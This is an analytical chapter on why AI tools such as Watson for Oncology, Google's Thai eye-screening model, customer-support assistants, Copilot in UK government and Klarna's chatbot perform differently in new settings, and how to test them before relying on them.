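Forecasts of how a tool will perform in a new setting can be wrong, and tools can reach new hospitals without anyone making a forecast. When a rollout disappoints, the hospital and the vendor can disagree about whether the tool or the hospital was at fault. This section looks at two medical systems that have a reputation for failing in new settings, although the evidence on both is more complicated. One is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which advised doctors on cancer treatment, and the other is a Google model that checks photographs for eye disease.

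### Four explanations for one bad result

| Explanation | What else should be true | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The tool was weak everywhere | It does no better at the original site on the same measure | Run the same version on cases from both sites |
| The new site lacked a condition | Results improve when someone supplies the condition | Supply it, or compare cases at the site with and without it |
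| People used the tool differently | Staff ignored it, used it on other cases or acted on it in other ways | Read the usage logs and watch people work |
| The measure misled | A measure closer to patients' benefit gives a different answer | Follow what happened to the patients |

Several of these can be true at once. The last can also apply to the original success, in which case there may have been no real success to repeat. Using a different measure can make the same tool look worse, as when Michigan's researchers and Epic defined sepsis differently.

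Some projects end before anyone can judge the tool. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent more than three years and $60 million on its own adviser based on IBM's Watson, then shelved it. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the health news site STAT, reports internal allegations of overspending, delays and mismanagement. The project's leader also described countless hours spent making the software handle abbreviations and errors in medical records. IBM said the project was separate from Watson for Oncology. The MD Anderson project's collapse shows how hard such a system is to build and run, but not whether the finished system's advice would have helped patients.

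### Watson for Oncology in India and South Korea

A doctor using Watson for Oncology entered a patient's details, and the system sorted possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained the system. Other hospitals mostly tested it by counting how often its advice matched the treatment their own specialists had chosen, a measure called *concordance*.

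IBM's press release *ASCO 2017* (2017) reported that Watson agreed with a panel of specialists at a hospital in Bangalore, India, in 96% of lung cancer cases. Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors* gave the exact figure as 96.4% of 112 cases. Agreement was much lower in Shin, Lee and colleagues' *Use of a cognitive computing system for treatment of colon and gastric cancer* (2017). For 90 (49%) of 185 patients with advanced stomach cancer at Gil Medical Centre in Incheon, the hospital's panel had chosen a treatment that Watson listed as recommended or for consideration.

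Ricci, in *Studies show IBM Watson reaches mostly same cancer decisions as doctors*, gives the stomach cancer figure as 43%, but the correct figure is 49%, based on the counts in Shin and colleagues' abstract. IBM's press release included the Korean hospital's colon cancer result, 73%, but left out its stomach cancer result. IBM did report the 49% in a blog post, *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, and attributed it to local treatment guidelines and drug availability.

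The 96% and 49% figures come from different diseases as well as different hospitals, so they don't show that Watson worked in India and failed in Korea. For colon cancer, the figures were 81% in Bangalore and 73% in Incheon, a gap that could just about be due to chance. The stage of the disease made far more difference than the country. Among the Korean colon cancer patients, agreement was 85% for those having additional treatment after surgery and 40% for those whose cancer had spread.

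*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson. The lowest and highest figures in its tables come from the same Chinese study, 11.9% for stomach cancer (42 patients) and 95.8% for ovarian cancer (24 patients). The groups were small, but chance can't explain a gap that large.

Results vary widely even for stomach cancer alone. The table also includes Choi, Chung and colleagues' *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology among Patients with Advanced Gastric Cancer* (2019) and Tian, Liu and colleagues' *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (2020).

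| Source | Place | Patients | Matched "recommended" | Matched "recommended" or "for consideration" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Incheon, South Korea | 185 | Not given | 49% |
| Choi and colleagues | Incheon, same hospital | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Tian and colleagues | Qingdao, China | 235 | 43.0% | 54.5% |
| Wu and colleagues' review | Daegu, South Korea | 322 | 73.0% | 87.0% |

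Choi and colleagues' two figures, 88% and 42%, describe the same 65 patients, so a vendor could report the first and a critic the second. Their 88% is far above the 49% that Shin and colleagues found at the same hospital with the same broad definition, perhaps because the two groups of patients differed. But Choi and colleagues write in one place that the panel had already made its recommendations, and in another that it made its final decision with reference to Watson's. If the doctors saw Watson's advice first, that alone could have raised the agreement.

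### Why the advice differed

Tian and colleagues examined the 107 Qingdao patients whose treatment did not match Watson's advice. More than half, 55, had received S-1 and oxaliplatin, a drug combination that is common in China but that Watson could not suggest. If Watson had offered it as an acceptable option, agreement would have risen from 54.5% to 77.9%. This is a gap in the product, but it matters only where doctors use the combination, so it is easy to mistake for a problem with the hospital.

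Insurance was a different kind of obstacle because it came from the health system in which Watson was used. South Korea's national insurance did not cover one of the drug combinations that Watson recommended for some stomach cancers. IBM could have given Watson data on which drugs were covered, but that would not have made the others affordable.

At the stricter level of agreement, Choi and colleagues sorted all 38 mismatches by cause. Thirty were differences over which drugs to give or whether to add radiotherapy. Three patients refused a drug because of its cost, and three wanted to join a clinical trial. The researchers blamed Watson in only two cases, for ignoring a complicated medical history.

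The clearest evidence about a cause comes from a change in South Korea's insurance rules. *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's advice with the treatment of 656 colon cancer patients at the Incheon hospital between 2009 and 2016. During those years, the national insurance began to pay for newer drugs called biologics. Wu and colleagues report that agreement for patients whose cancer had spread fell from 64.2% before the change to 20.3% after it, because the doctors adopted the new drugs while Watson continued to favour older chemotherapy.

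Here the hospital and the disease stayed the same while one known condition changed. Other habits may have changed over the same years, but this is better evidence than a comparison between India and Korea. Agreement can also be a badly misleading measure. Watson's score fell by two-thirds when patients gained access to more treatments, so if the new drugs helped them, agreement fell while their care improved.

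### What agreement measures

According to the STAT investigation, doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York trained Watson on their own treatment preferences, not on data about which patients lived longer. One of them, Andrew Seidman, called this "a very unapologetic bias" and defended it as the product of vast experience. Agreement with Watson therefore measures how closely a hospital's practice resembles theirs.

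A small American test fits this. McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, showed breast cancer cases to three specialists in New Jersey. The one who had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering five years earlier chose Watson's recommended treatment 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the other two, although this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.1).

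A high score and a low score also differ in how much they reveal. Suppose that each of 100 patients has two possible treatments, one better than the other, and that the local doctors choose the better one for 60 patients. Wherever Watson and the doctors disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on *D* patients, and the doctors are right about *d* of those, then

patients for whom Watson chooses the better treatment = 60 + *D* − 2*d*

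| Agreement | Disagreements (*D*) | Patients for whom Watson could be right |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 4 | 56 to 64 |
| 49% | 51 | 9 to 89 |

With 96% agreement, Watson must be about as good as the local doctors, whether they are excellent or mediocre. It also can't help them much, because following its advice would improve treatment for at most 4% of patients. With 49% agreement, Watson could be far better than the doctors or far worse. Patients often have several acceptable treatments, which makes low agreement even harder to interpret.

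In *Physicians' Perceptions of and Satisfaction With Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Treatment*, a review that IBM funded, Emani, Rui and colleagues accept that concordance does not measure accuracy. So the Indian figure is not evidence of a success that the Korean hospital failed to repeat.

Watson could still be useful if it reproduces the panel's decisions, because it could extend them to patients the panel doesn't discuss. S. P. Somashekhar, of the Indian hospital group, told STAT that for every case its panel of 20 doctors discussed, there were five it had no time for. Watson would help those patients if the panel chooses well and their cases resemble the ones it discusses. Emani and colleagues also cite an Indian study in which a panel revised its treatment for 136 of 1,000 patients after seeing Watson's information, mostly because of evidence about newer treatments. The number of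 revised decisions doesn't show whether those patients did better.

### The hospital in Copenhagen

Oncologists at Rigshospitalet, a leading Danish hospital, tried Watson on 31 invented patients in 2017. About a third of its advice matched their own practice, about a third was somewhat similar, and the rest was completely different. The oncologists objected that Watson gave too much weight to American studies and too little to large European ones, and the hospital decided not to buy it.

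With so few cases, a match rate of one in three could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 50%. Counting the partly similar advice as a match, as was done elsewhere with "for consideration", would raise the rate to about two-thirds. The test shows that Danish and New York doctors treat cancer differently, but not whose patients do better, because the patients were invented and nobody could follow them. The hospital's decision was still sensible, because it had no evidence that changing a large share of its treatments would help anyone.

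Adapting the software to local practice would raise the score without necessarily making the tool more useful. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand uses Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer. Nan Chen, who ran the hospital's Watson programme, told STAT that doctors saw little point in adding their own treatments to the system just so it could recommend them back.

### A hospital without cancer specialists

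Chen thought the adapted version was far more valuable at a hospital in Mongolia that had no oncologists. Doctors there followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. This would be the highest concordance figure of all, but only because none of the doctors had the expertise to disagree.

McNamara and colleagues measured how Watson's advice influenced oncologists' treatment choices. Oncologists who did not specialise in breast cancer chose a treatment that Watson rated acceptable in 75.5% of cases before seeing its advice and in 95.3% afterwards. The rate for breast cancer specialists hardly changed, from 89.7% to 88.5%. McNamara and colleagues call the increase among non-specialists an improvement, which assumes that Watson's recommendations were better than the oncologists' original choices.

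Patients in Mongolia may well have benefited from Watson. A generalist there probably has more to learn from New York specialists than a Danish oncologist does, so Watson could have had its largest effect in a place unlike the hospital that trained it. Those generalists would also have been the least able to notice bad advice. The evidence that patients benefited is Chen's own account, and Chen's company was the hospital's majority owner. A randomized trial could have settled whether Watson helped, which is otherwise hard to tell because a cancer patient may live or die for many reasons besides the choice of drug. Andrew Norden, a former IBM executive, dismissed the idea that IBM should have run one before selling Watson. He compared Watson to parachutes, which nobody tests that way, but a parachute's benefit is obvious without a trial.

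Tian and colleagues found that patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for an average of 30.0 months, and the others for 16.4. The gap remained after they adjusted for the stage of the disease and some other factors. But Watson played no part in anyone's treatment, because the researchers entered the cases afterwards. Patients with unusual or more serious problems are more likely to get unusual treatment and to die sooner, which could explain some of the gap. About half of the unmatched patients received the Chinese drug combination, which Tian and colleagues consider as effective as the closest treatment that Watson offered. If they are right, that choice of drugs can't explain why so many of the unmatched patients died earlier.

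Researchers now judge language models in the same way. Wu and colleagues found 15 studies that compared chatbots' cancer advice with the decisions of specialist panels or similar references. *Analysis of large language model decision making in hormone receptor positive human epidermal growth factor receptor 2–negative early breast cancer* (Buonaiuto, 2026) compared GPT-4o with clinicians on 844 patients. Researchers can use such studies to check for obviously strange advice. To learn whether a tool helps, they need an outcome that doesn't depend on local habits, such as the cancers counted in the Swedish mammography trial.

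### Google's eye-screening model in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. Thailand has around 4.5 million diabetes patients and only about 200 retina specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes at check-ups and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, whose reply can take up to ten weeks. Google's model could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

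Researchers had already tested the model on 25,326 photographs from the country's national screening programme, and it identified the disease about as accurately as specialists. All the photographs were *gradable*, meaning clear enough to judge.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), Google researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. The model classed some photographs as ungradable because they were blurred or had dark patches. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) explains that lighting varied between clinics. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that the model rejected more than 20% of patients' images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39%, and mentions poor internet connections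 and disrupted routines.

A later study complicates the apparent conclusion that this tool worked in the laboratory but failed in the clinic. Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, tested the model on patients as they came in for screening. It caught 91.4% of those with sight-threatening disease and correctly cleared 95.4% of the others. Retina specialists who checked the same screenings caught 84.8% and cleared 95.5%.

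These results are strong evidence against the first explanation, that the model was simply weak. The two studies may describe partly the same rollout, since Beede's team made its visits alongside a study of the model's performance in the clinics, and the two papers share authors. If the studies do overlap, the model was accurate in the same clinics, and during the same period, in which it was frustrating to use.

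The journal commentary *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* lists other questions that the later study leaves open, including whether immediate results make patients more likely to attend a referral and whether the system frees specialists for other work. Both matter more to patients than a small difference in accuracy, because a correct result can't save a patient's sight if the patient never sees a specialist.

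### What happens to the photographs the model rejects

A model's accuracy on gradable photographs can stay the same while the usefulness of the whole service changes. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have sight-threatening disease, and the model rejects the photographs of 20% of people with the disease and 20% of those without it. On the rest, it performs as it did in the later Thai study. The usefulness of the service then depends on what the clinic does with the 200 people whose photographs the model rejected.

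| Rule for rejected photographs | Sick people referred | Healthy people referred |
|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone | 93 of 100 | 213 of 900 |
| Send everyone home | 73 of 100 | 33 of 900 |
| Ask a specialist to look first | Up to about 90 of 100 | About 41 of 900 or more |

The last row assumes that specialists read these photographs as accurately as they read the others in the study, which is optimistic.

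Under the first rule, 180 of the 213 unnecessary referrals come from rejected photographs and the other 33 from the model's mistakes. The Thai project began with this rule, but Beede reports that the team later had eye specialists review ungradable photographs together with the patient's medical records, to spare people unnecessary travel, missed work and worry. This changed how the clinics used the model without changing its accuracy.

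The rejection rate matters just as much. If a clinic referred everyone with a rejected photograph, it would refer about 110 healthy people at a rejection rate of 8% and about 376 at 39%. A buyer who sees only the model's accuracy on gradable photographs would expect the same service at both rates.

### Why the model rejected them

Poor lighting is a problem with the setting, and a clinic can fix it with a curtain, but the model's threshold for an acceptable photograph is part of the product. Beede and colleagues describe a tension between that threshold and the quality of photographs that clinics with limited resources can take. Better photographs or a looser threshold would each reduce the rejections, so it makes little sense to blame only one of them. A looser threshold carries a different risk, however, because a model that accepts blurred photographs may miss disease.

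Specialists could narrow down the cause by looking at the rejected photographs without knowing the model's decisions. If they can read most of them accurately, the threshold is probably too strict. If they can't, the cause is the room, the camera, the photographer or the patient's eye. A cataract, for example, can blur a picture even when a skilled nurse takes it.

The effect of the photographer's skill is harder to isolate. Specialist eye clinics may get clearer pictures than general clinics because they employ trained photographers, but they may also have better cameras, darker rooms and different patients. A fair test would have a trained photographer and a clinic nurse each photograph the same patients, in random order, with the same camera in the same room. Repeating some of the photographs with the lights dimmed would show how much darkness improves the pictures, and whether it helps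 the nurse more than the photographer.

The overall rejection rates reported from Thailand don't separate these causes. A clinic manager elsewhere can learn from these rates that rejections may be common, but not how many rejections a curtain or a day's training would prevent.

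## What company and government rollouts show

Companies and government departments have adopted AI assistants much faster than researchers have tested them, and many published results come from people who sell or manage the tools. Disappointing results here can have the same four explanations as in hospitals (a weak tool, a missing condition, different use or a misleading measure), and claims of success need similar scrutiny.

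### A support tool built from skilled agents' chats

In *Generative AI at Work* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses in text chats that took about 40 minutes each. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggested replies and linked to the company's internal documentation. Agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

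Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as agents who had worked for more than six months without it.

These figures come mainly from a gradual rollout in which managers chose who got the tool first. Before getting it, the agents they chose resolved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. Allowing for each agent's starting level and growing experience lowers the estimated gain from 24% to 15%. The company had also run a small randomized pilot, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on its control group, so they compared the pilot's users with all other agents and found similar effects.

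The vendor had trained the tool on the company's own chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers. Several findings suggest that the tool passed on what those agents knew. After the rollout, less skilled agents' wording became more like that of skilled agents. Among equally common problems, the tool cut the time agents took by 15% on problems they had rarely met and by 10% on those they knew best. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely also stayed faster during outages, when it suggested nothing, so they had probably learned from it. The outage estimates are noisy, but the findings are consistent with one another.

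### What a firm without those chats would get

The skilled agents' chats are a domain-given condition, but they are easy to miss because they are already built into the tool by the time anyone uses it. The customer supplied the recorded chats, a record of how each one ended, the documentation, and staff worth imitating, while the language model and the training method came from the vendor.

The study can't show how much the tool would help a firm without these things, because it did not compare versions of the tool with different training data. Some of the benefit would probably remain, since agents' English became clearer and more idiomatic, especially in the Philippines, and a general language model can help with that anywhere. But it can't explain how a particular company's payroll software fails without information about those failures. The tool made no suggestions when it had too little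 data on a topic, which could happen often at a firm with a new product. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note that products and customers' questions were fairly stable at the company they studied, and warn that a tool trained on old chats could spread outdated advice elsewhere.

Today's models are far better than GPT-3 and may be able to work out good answers from the manuals alone. A firm could test this by randomly assigning new agents one of three versions: a current model with the manuals, the same model with the manuals and all the firm's past chats, or the second version with extra weight on the best agents' chats. The comparison would show whether the chats add anything and whether it matters who wrote them.

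Later versions of the tool could also have fewer good examples to train on if skilled agents stop writing their own answers. These agents followed more of the tool's suggestions over time, even though doing so seemed to make their chats slightly worse. The study found no sign of a shortage yet, since agents who joined later gained about as much in their first month as those who joined earlier.

### A randomized trial at Alibaba

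*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of another support tool. For four weeks in early 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Alibaba, too, had trained the assistant on its own customer-service chats.

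| | American software company | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Gradual rollout | Randomized trial |
| Length of a typical chat | About 40 minutes | About 8 minutes |
| Effect on length of chat | 8.5% shorter | 1.1% shorter |
| Effect on customer ratings | Hardly any | Up 0.04 on a five-point scale |
| Effect on solving the problem | No significant change in the share resolved | No significant change in repeat contacts |
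| Most skilled agents | Slightly lower quality | Lower ratings and more repeat contacts |

At Alibaba, the tool saved only about five seconds per chat. One reason is that agents used its suggestions in only 21.5% of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them shortened chats by 4.1%. The comparison group also had a searchable library of standard replies and procedures, and a chatbot had already dealt with some customers before they reached an agent, so the new assistant may have helped less. The two companies' tools, customers and products also differed, so the studies can't show which reason matters most.

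The two companies' results are easier to compare by skill level, since at both the weakest agents gained most and the best did slightly worse on quality. An agent who tops the ratings one month will often slip back the next, which can look like harm from a new tool. Alibaba's trial accounts for this by comparing top-rated agents who had the tool with top-rated agents who didn't, since both groups would slip back. Ni and colleagues suggest that the tool disrupted the routines of the best agents, who handle several chats at once. Those who used it spent longer in other chats before returning to each customer. Even these agents were fairly new to the job, so the trial does not show how the tool would affect veterans.

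Results from two companies using different tools are still weak evidence of how one tool would perform in a new setting. A vendor with several customers could run the same trial of the same version at each, and report the effect for new and experienced agents separately.

### Why novices sometimes gain more and sometimes less

In other studies, the people who started ahead gained more, as the stronger students did with the AI tutor in Sierra Leone. Either pattern can occur because experts have less to learn from a tool but are better at recognising its good suggestions.

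Suppose a tool suggests the right answer to 80% of questions, and that out of 100 answers, novices already know 40 and experts know 75. The tool could then supply 48 of the 60 answers that novices lack and 20 of the 25 that experts lack.

| | Gain if users recognise every right answer | Gain if novices recognise 30% and experts 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 48 | 14 |
| Experts | 20 | 18 |

The tool is the same in both columns, but novices gain more in the first and experts gain more in the second. The example doesn't include wrong suggestions, which could reduce either group's gain.

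Customer support is probably closer to the first column. An agent can suggest a fix and often hear within minutes whether it worked. Members of the public in the British medical chatbot trial had no such feedback. A firm can therefore expect novices to gain most where the tool contains experts' knowledge and its answers are easy to check. At IG Group, novices also gained most in planning articles, a task that may have met both conditions.

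### A Brazilian method that moved with its manager

*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes the transfer of a method for using AI from one government office to another in Brazil's Federal District. Staff took a 20-hour course and used free versions of commercial chatbots, along with custom assistants loaded with the laws relevant to their work. People reviewed every document before it left the office.

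| | Health department's control office | Economic development department's control office |
|---|---|---|
| Years compared | 2023 and 2024 | 2024 and 2025 |
| Average time per case | 17.9 days, then 14.7 | 34 days, then 17 |
| Cases handled | 1,752, then 1,581 | 256, then 336 |

Gomes designed the method, taught the course and managed both offices. Gomes acknowledges that the method's effect can't be separated in these two cases from that of the change of leadership or the new workflows that came with it. Gomes still considers training the simplest explanation, because the improvement happened in two different offices, output per case did not fall, and the largest time savings were in the kinds of work the method targets.

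The first two points would also be true if Gomes were simply a good manager. The third is less convincing than it sounds. At the health office, the average time for cases about enforcing decisions fell from 17.8 days to 0.8. That time is measured from when a case arrives until the office finishes with it, so it includes time in the queue. Faster drafting alone seems unlikely to save 17 days, but a manager could save that much by having staff handle those cases as they arrive.

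The health office also handled 10% fewer cases in 2024, which would tend to shorten the queue. The government's training school did not approve the course until July, more than halfway through the year "with AI", though staff may have started using the assistants earlier. Monthly processing times would help separate the effects of management and training by showing whether the improvement began when the new manager arrived or after the course.

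The second office handled more cases, so a lighter workload can't explain its improvement. But its baseline year, 2024, was unusually quiet. The office produced 5.5 technical reports a month that year and 10.2 in 2025, a rise of about 85%. Compared with 2023, when it produced 6.8 a month, the rise is 50%.

Much of the software did not move either. The second office built new assistants for its own subjects, such as public procurement, and wrote its own rules for using them. The transfer consisted mainly of a course and a person who knew how to put it into practice. Who runs a programme may matter as much as its design, as with the contract teachers in Kenya.

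The Federal District may already have the data for a better test. The course was open to staff from every department, so some offices may have sent people on it while keeping the same manager. The government could compare those offices' processing times with those of offices that sent nobody. If places on the course are scarce, it could randomly choose which offices go first.

### The same assistant in UK government departments

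Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into office software such as Word, Excel and Outlook. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 staff at 12 British public bodies. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covered 3,549 staff, and the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covered 1,000. Both departments also took part in the larger trial, so the three results are not independent.

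| Evaluation | How it measured time | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | Users picked a range, from under 5 minutes a day to over an hour | None | 26 minutes saved a day |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Surveys of users and non-users | Non-users, with statistical adjustments | 19 minutes saved a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | Diaries, plus a few observed tasks | Users' own estimates, plus five non-users | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 lost, depending on the task |

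The seven-minute gap could come entirely from differences in the questions and comparison groups, so it doesn't show that Copilot worked less well at Work and Pensions than elsewhere.

The diaries at Business and Trade also allow a rough daily estimate. Multiplying the average saving for each kind of task by the number of times people recorded it gives about 610 hours in a week for 300 people, or 24 minutes each per working day. The three results are close, but they all rely on people's own accounts of their time, so they could all be wrong if people misjudge it in the same way.

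The Department for Business and Trade watched six Copilot users and five non-users do set tasks. An assessor scored the work without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Saving in the diaries | Saving when observed | Accuracy out of 5, with and without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 48 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.0 and 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 12 minutes | 13 seconds | 4.3 and 4.0 |
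| Making slides | None | 8 minutes | 1.5 and 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 36 minutes | 4 minutes lost | 1.5 and 2.7 |

Only 11 people were observed, so the results could easily reflect differences in skill, and everyday tasks may be longer than the ones in the test. These results are too weak to replace the diaries, but they do show why the time a task takes should not be the only measure. Making slides eight minutes faster saves no time overall if a colleague then spends half an hour correcting them.

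The diaries also show that the estimated time saved depends heavily on what counts as a saving. Users first reported saving an average of two hours on each data-analysis task. The department then counted time as lost if people had not used Copilot's output or had done the task only because they had Copilot. That cut the average to 0.6 hours. For generating images, the same correction turned a saving of 1.5 hours into a loss of 0.5 hours.

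Survey respondents were probably keener than average. In the cross-government trial, only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If that 20% saved no time and everyone else saved as much as the respondents who used Copilot, the average saving would be about 21 minutes a day instead of 26. If only the respondents saved time, it would be nine minutes.

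In the Department for Work and Pensions trial, the comparison with non-users makes the estimate more credible, but licences went to volunteers and people their colleagues had nominated. The evaluators adjusted for attitudes to AI, among other things, but had no measurements from before the trial. Only head-office staff took part, so the result is a poor guide to how much time a Jobcentre adviser would save.

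Business and Trade came closer to a randomized trial than its report suggests. It gave about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff to make the pilot more representative. The department could have used similar staff who were not chosen as a control group and compared the two groups on something it recorded for everyone, such as how quickly teams answered correspondence. Instead, it used the diaries, only 18% of which came from the randomly chosen staff.

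The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that saving time had made staff more productive, though it had collected little data on the question. Some staff used the time for strategic work, and others for training or a walk at lunch. These may all be good uses of time, but a department that expects to handle more cases would have to count how many it handles.

### The claim that 95% of pilots bring no return

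*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project, stated that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. Many people soon cited the figure to say that nearly all company pilots fail.

Accounts differ on what counts as success. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes the report as finding that 5% of integrated pilots were extracting "millions in value", while most had no measurable effect on profit and loss. Estrada (2025), in a newsletter for finance executives, wrote that the successful 5% achieved rapid revenue growth. A pilot that saved $200,000 would not count as a success by either description.

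A useful tool can also have no visible effect on a company's profit. Suppose a company with 10,000 employees gives a tool to 200 of them and each saves 10% of their time. The time saved is equivalent to 20 full-time jobs, or 0.2% of the workforce. Unless the company reduces paid hours or sells more, its profit stays the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that with the support tool they studied, the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours, but it would have saved money only if managers had cut hours or hired fewer people.

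MIT NANDA surveyed 153 leaders, conducted 52 interviews and reviewed more than 300 publicly described projects. These methods can show what executives have noticed, but not how the same teams would have done without the tools. The 5% figure may also rest on very few organisations. If it came from the 52 interviews, it would represent about three organisations, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%.

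It would also help to know how often other new software has a visible effect on company accounts after a similar period. Companies run pilots partly to find out which ideas to drop, so a high failure rate may be normal.

The report attributes the failures to poor learning and integration, not to the quality of the models. That is plausible, but the other three explanations are still possible. To support its explanation, the report would need to show that the same tool succeeded where companies had integrated it well and failed where they hadn't, and that the two groups did not differ in other important ways. A buyer should not treat 95% as the chance that a particular tool will fail.

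### Klarna's partial return to people

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer-service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told shareholders the assistant was doing the work of 700 employees, according to Finextra. In May 2025, Siemiatkowski said Klarna had given too much weight to cost and the result was "lower quality". The company began recruiting human agents.

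This was a smaller change than it sounds. Customer Experience Dive reported that the assistant was still handling two-thirds of enquiries. People had also been answering customers all along. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* explains that Klarna hoped the new remote workers would replace a few thousand outsourced agents. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "still AI-first". Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents.

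The evidence for the original success is also incomplete. Klarna said that response times had improved by 82% since the launch and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. Faster responses would be expected from any chatbot, because chatbots reply almost instantly. Repeat enquiries can fall because customers got the right answer or because they gave up. Both figures compare two periods, and Klarna's customers and products may also have changed between them.

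Comparing the assistant's average with the human agents' average would not settle the question, because the assistant probably gets the easier enquiries. Suppose that two-thirds of customers have easy enquiries, and that human agents satisfy 90% of them and 60% of the rest, or 80% overall. The company then gives all the easy enquiries to an assistant, which satisfies 85% of those customers.

| | Easy enquiries | Hard enquiries | All enquiries |
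|---|---|---|---|
| People answer everything | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Assistant answers the easy ones | 85% | 60% | 77% |

The assistant now scores 85% and the human agents 60%, even though the assistant does worse than people did on the same kind of enquiry and overall satisfaction has fallen. A company in this position could truthfully report impressive figures for its assistant and later complain of lower quality. Klarna has not published the figures that would show whether this happened.

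Another company might not be able to hand over so many enquiries to an assistant. Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* attributes the assistant's success to improving existing workflows and giving it clear instructions and high-quality documentation. This is an investor's account, but it suggests that Klarna supplied much of what the assistant needed.

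Klarna kept the assistant, so the tool was probably not useless. Siemiatkowski's explanation is that the company paid too much attention to cost, which is a problem with how it measured success. The assistant may also have handled some enquiries badly, or customers may have wanted the option of talking to a person, which Siemiatkowski called critical for the brand. To distinguish these explanations, Klarna could send a random share of each type of enquiry to human agents and compare how often they and the assistant solve the problem. It could also offer a random share of the assistant's customers the option of talking to a person, and see whether having the option makes them more satisfied even when they don't use it.

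## Testing at the new site before relying on the tool

Neither Klarna nor the British departments that tried Copilot published a randomized comparison, so nobody can say with much confidence how much their tools helped. A buyer can avoid this problem by planning a test before staff start using the tool. The test has five steps, and the buyer makes a decision after each one.

| Step | What it can show | Choice afterwards |
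|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure results without the tool | How much room there is to improve | Go on, or stop if a cheaper fix would do |
| 2. Run the tool silently on live cases | Whether its inputs arrive and its outputs are accurate | Go on, repair the inputs or settings, or stop |
| 3. Give it to ordinary staff in a randomized rollout | The effect of the tool at this site | Expand, stop, or look for a missing condition |
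| 4. Add or remove one condition | Whether the effect depends on it | Supply it, build it in, or do without it |
| 5. Monitor and retest | Whether the effect lasts | Continue, pause, or return to an earlier step |

An institution buying the tool has to do some of this work itself. Mukundan and colleagues propose a document called a Validity Case, which sets out the evidence for each claim the institution relies on. The vendor would supply evidence of what the system can do, and the institution would have to justify applying that evidence to its own people and workflow.

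Suppose a helpline handles 10,000 cases a year, with novices answering 80% of them and experts the rest. The helpline wants to use an AI assistant that did well at an office staffed mostly by experts. In a forecast that adjusts for the different mix of staff, the assistant raises the share of cases solved by 10 percentage points, from 26% to 36%.

### Measuring results without the tool

The 26% comes from the helpline's own records, which may define a solved case differently than the original trial did. The manager should check a sample using the trial's definition. A sample of 200 cases would give an estimate accurate to within about six points. If the true figure were 60%, the manager would have to redo the forecast.

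*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines, several of which apply at this stage. One is to record people's skill and their experience with AI before assigning anyone to a group, because the tool may affect later measurements. Another is to name one main outcome in advance, because an evaluator with ten outcomes to choose from will often find one that improved by chance.

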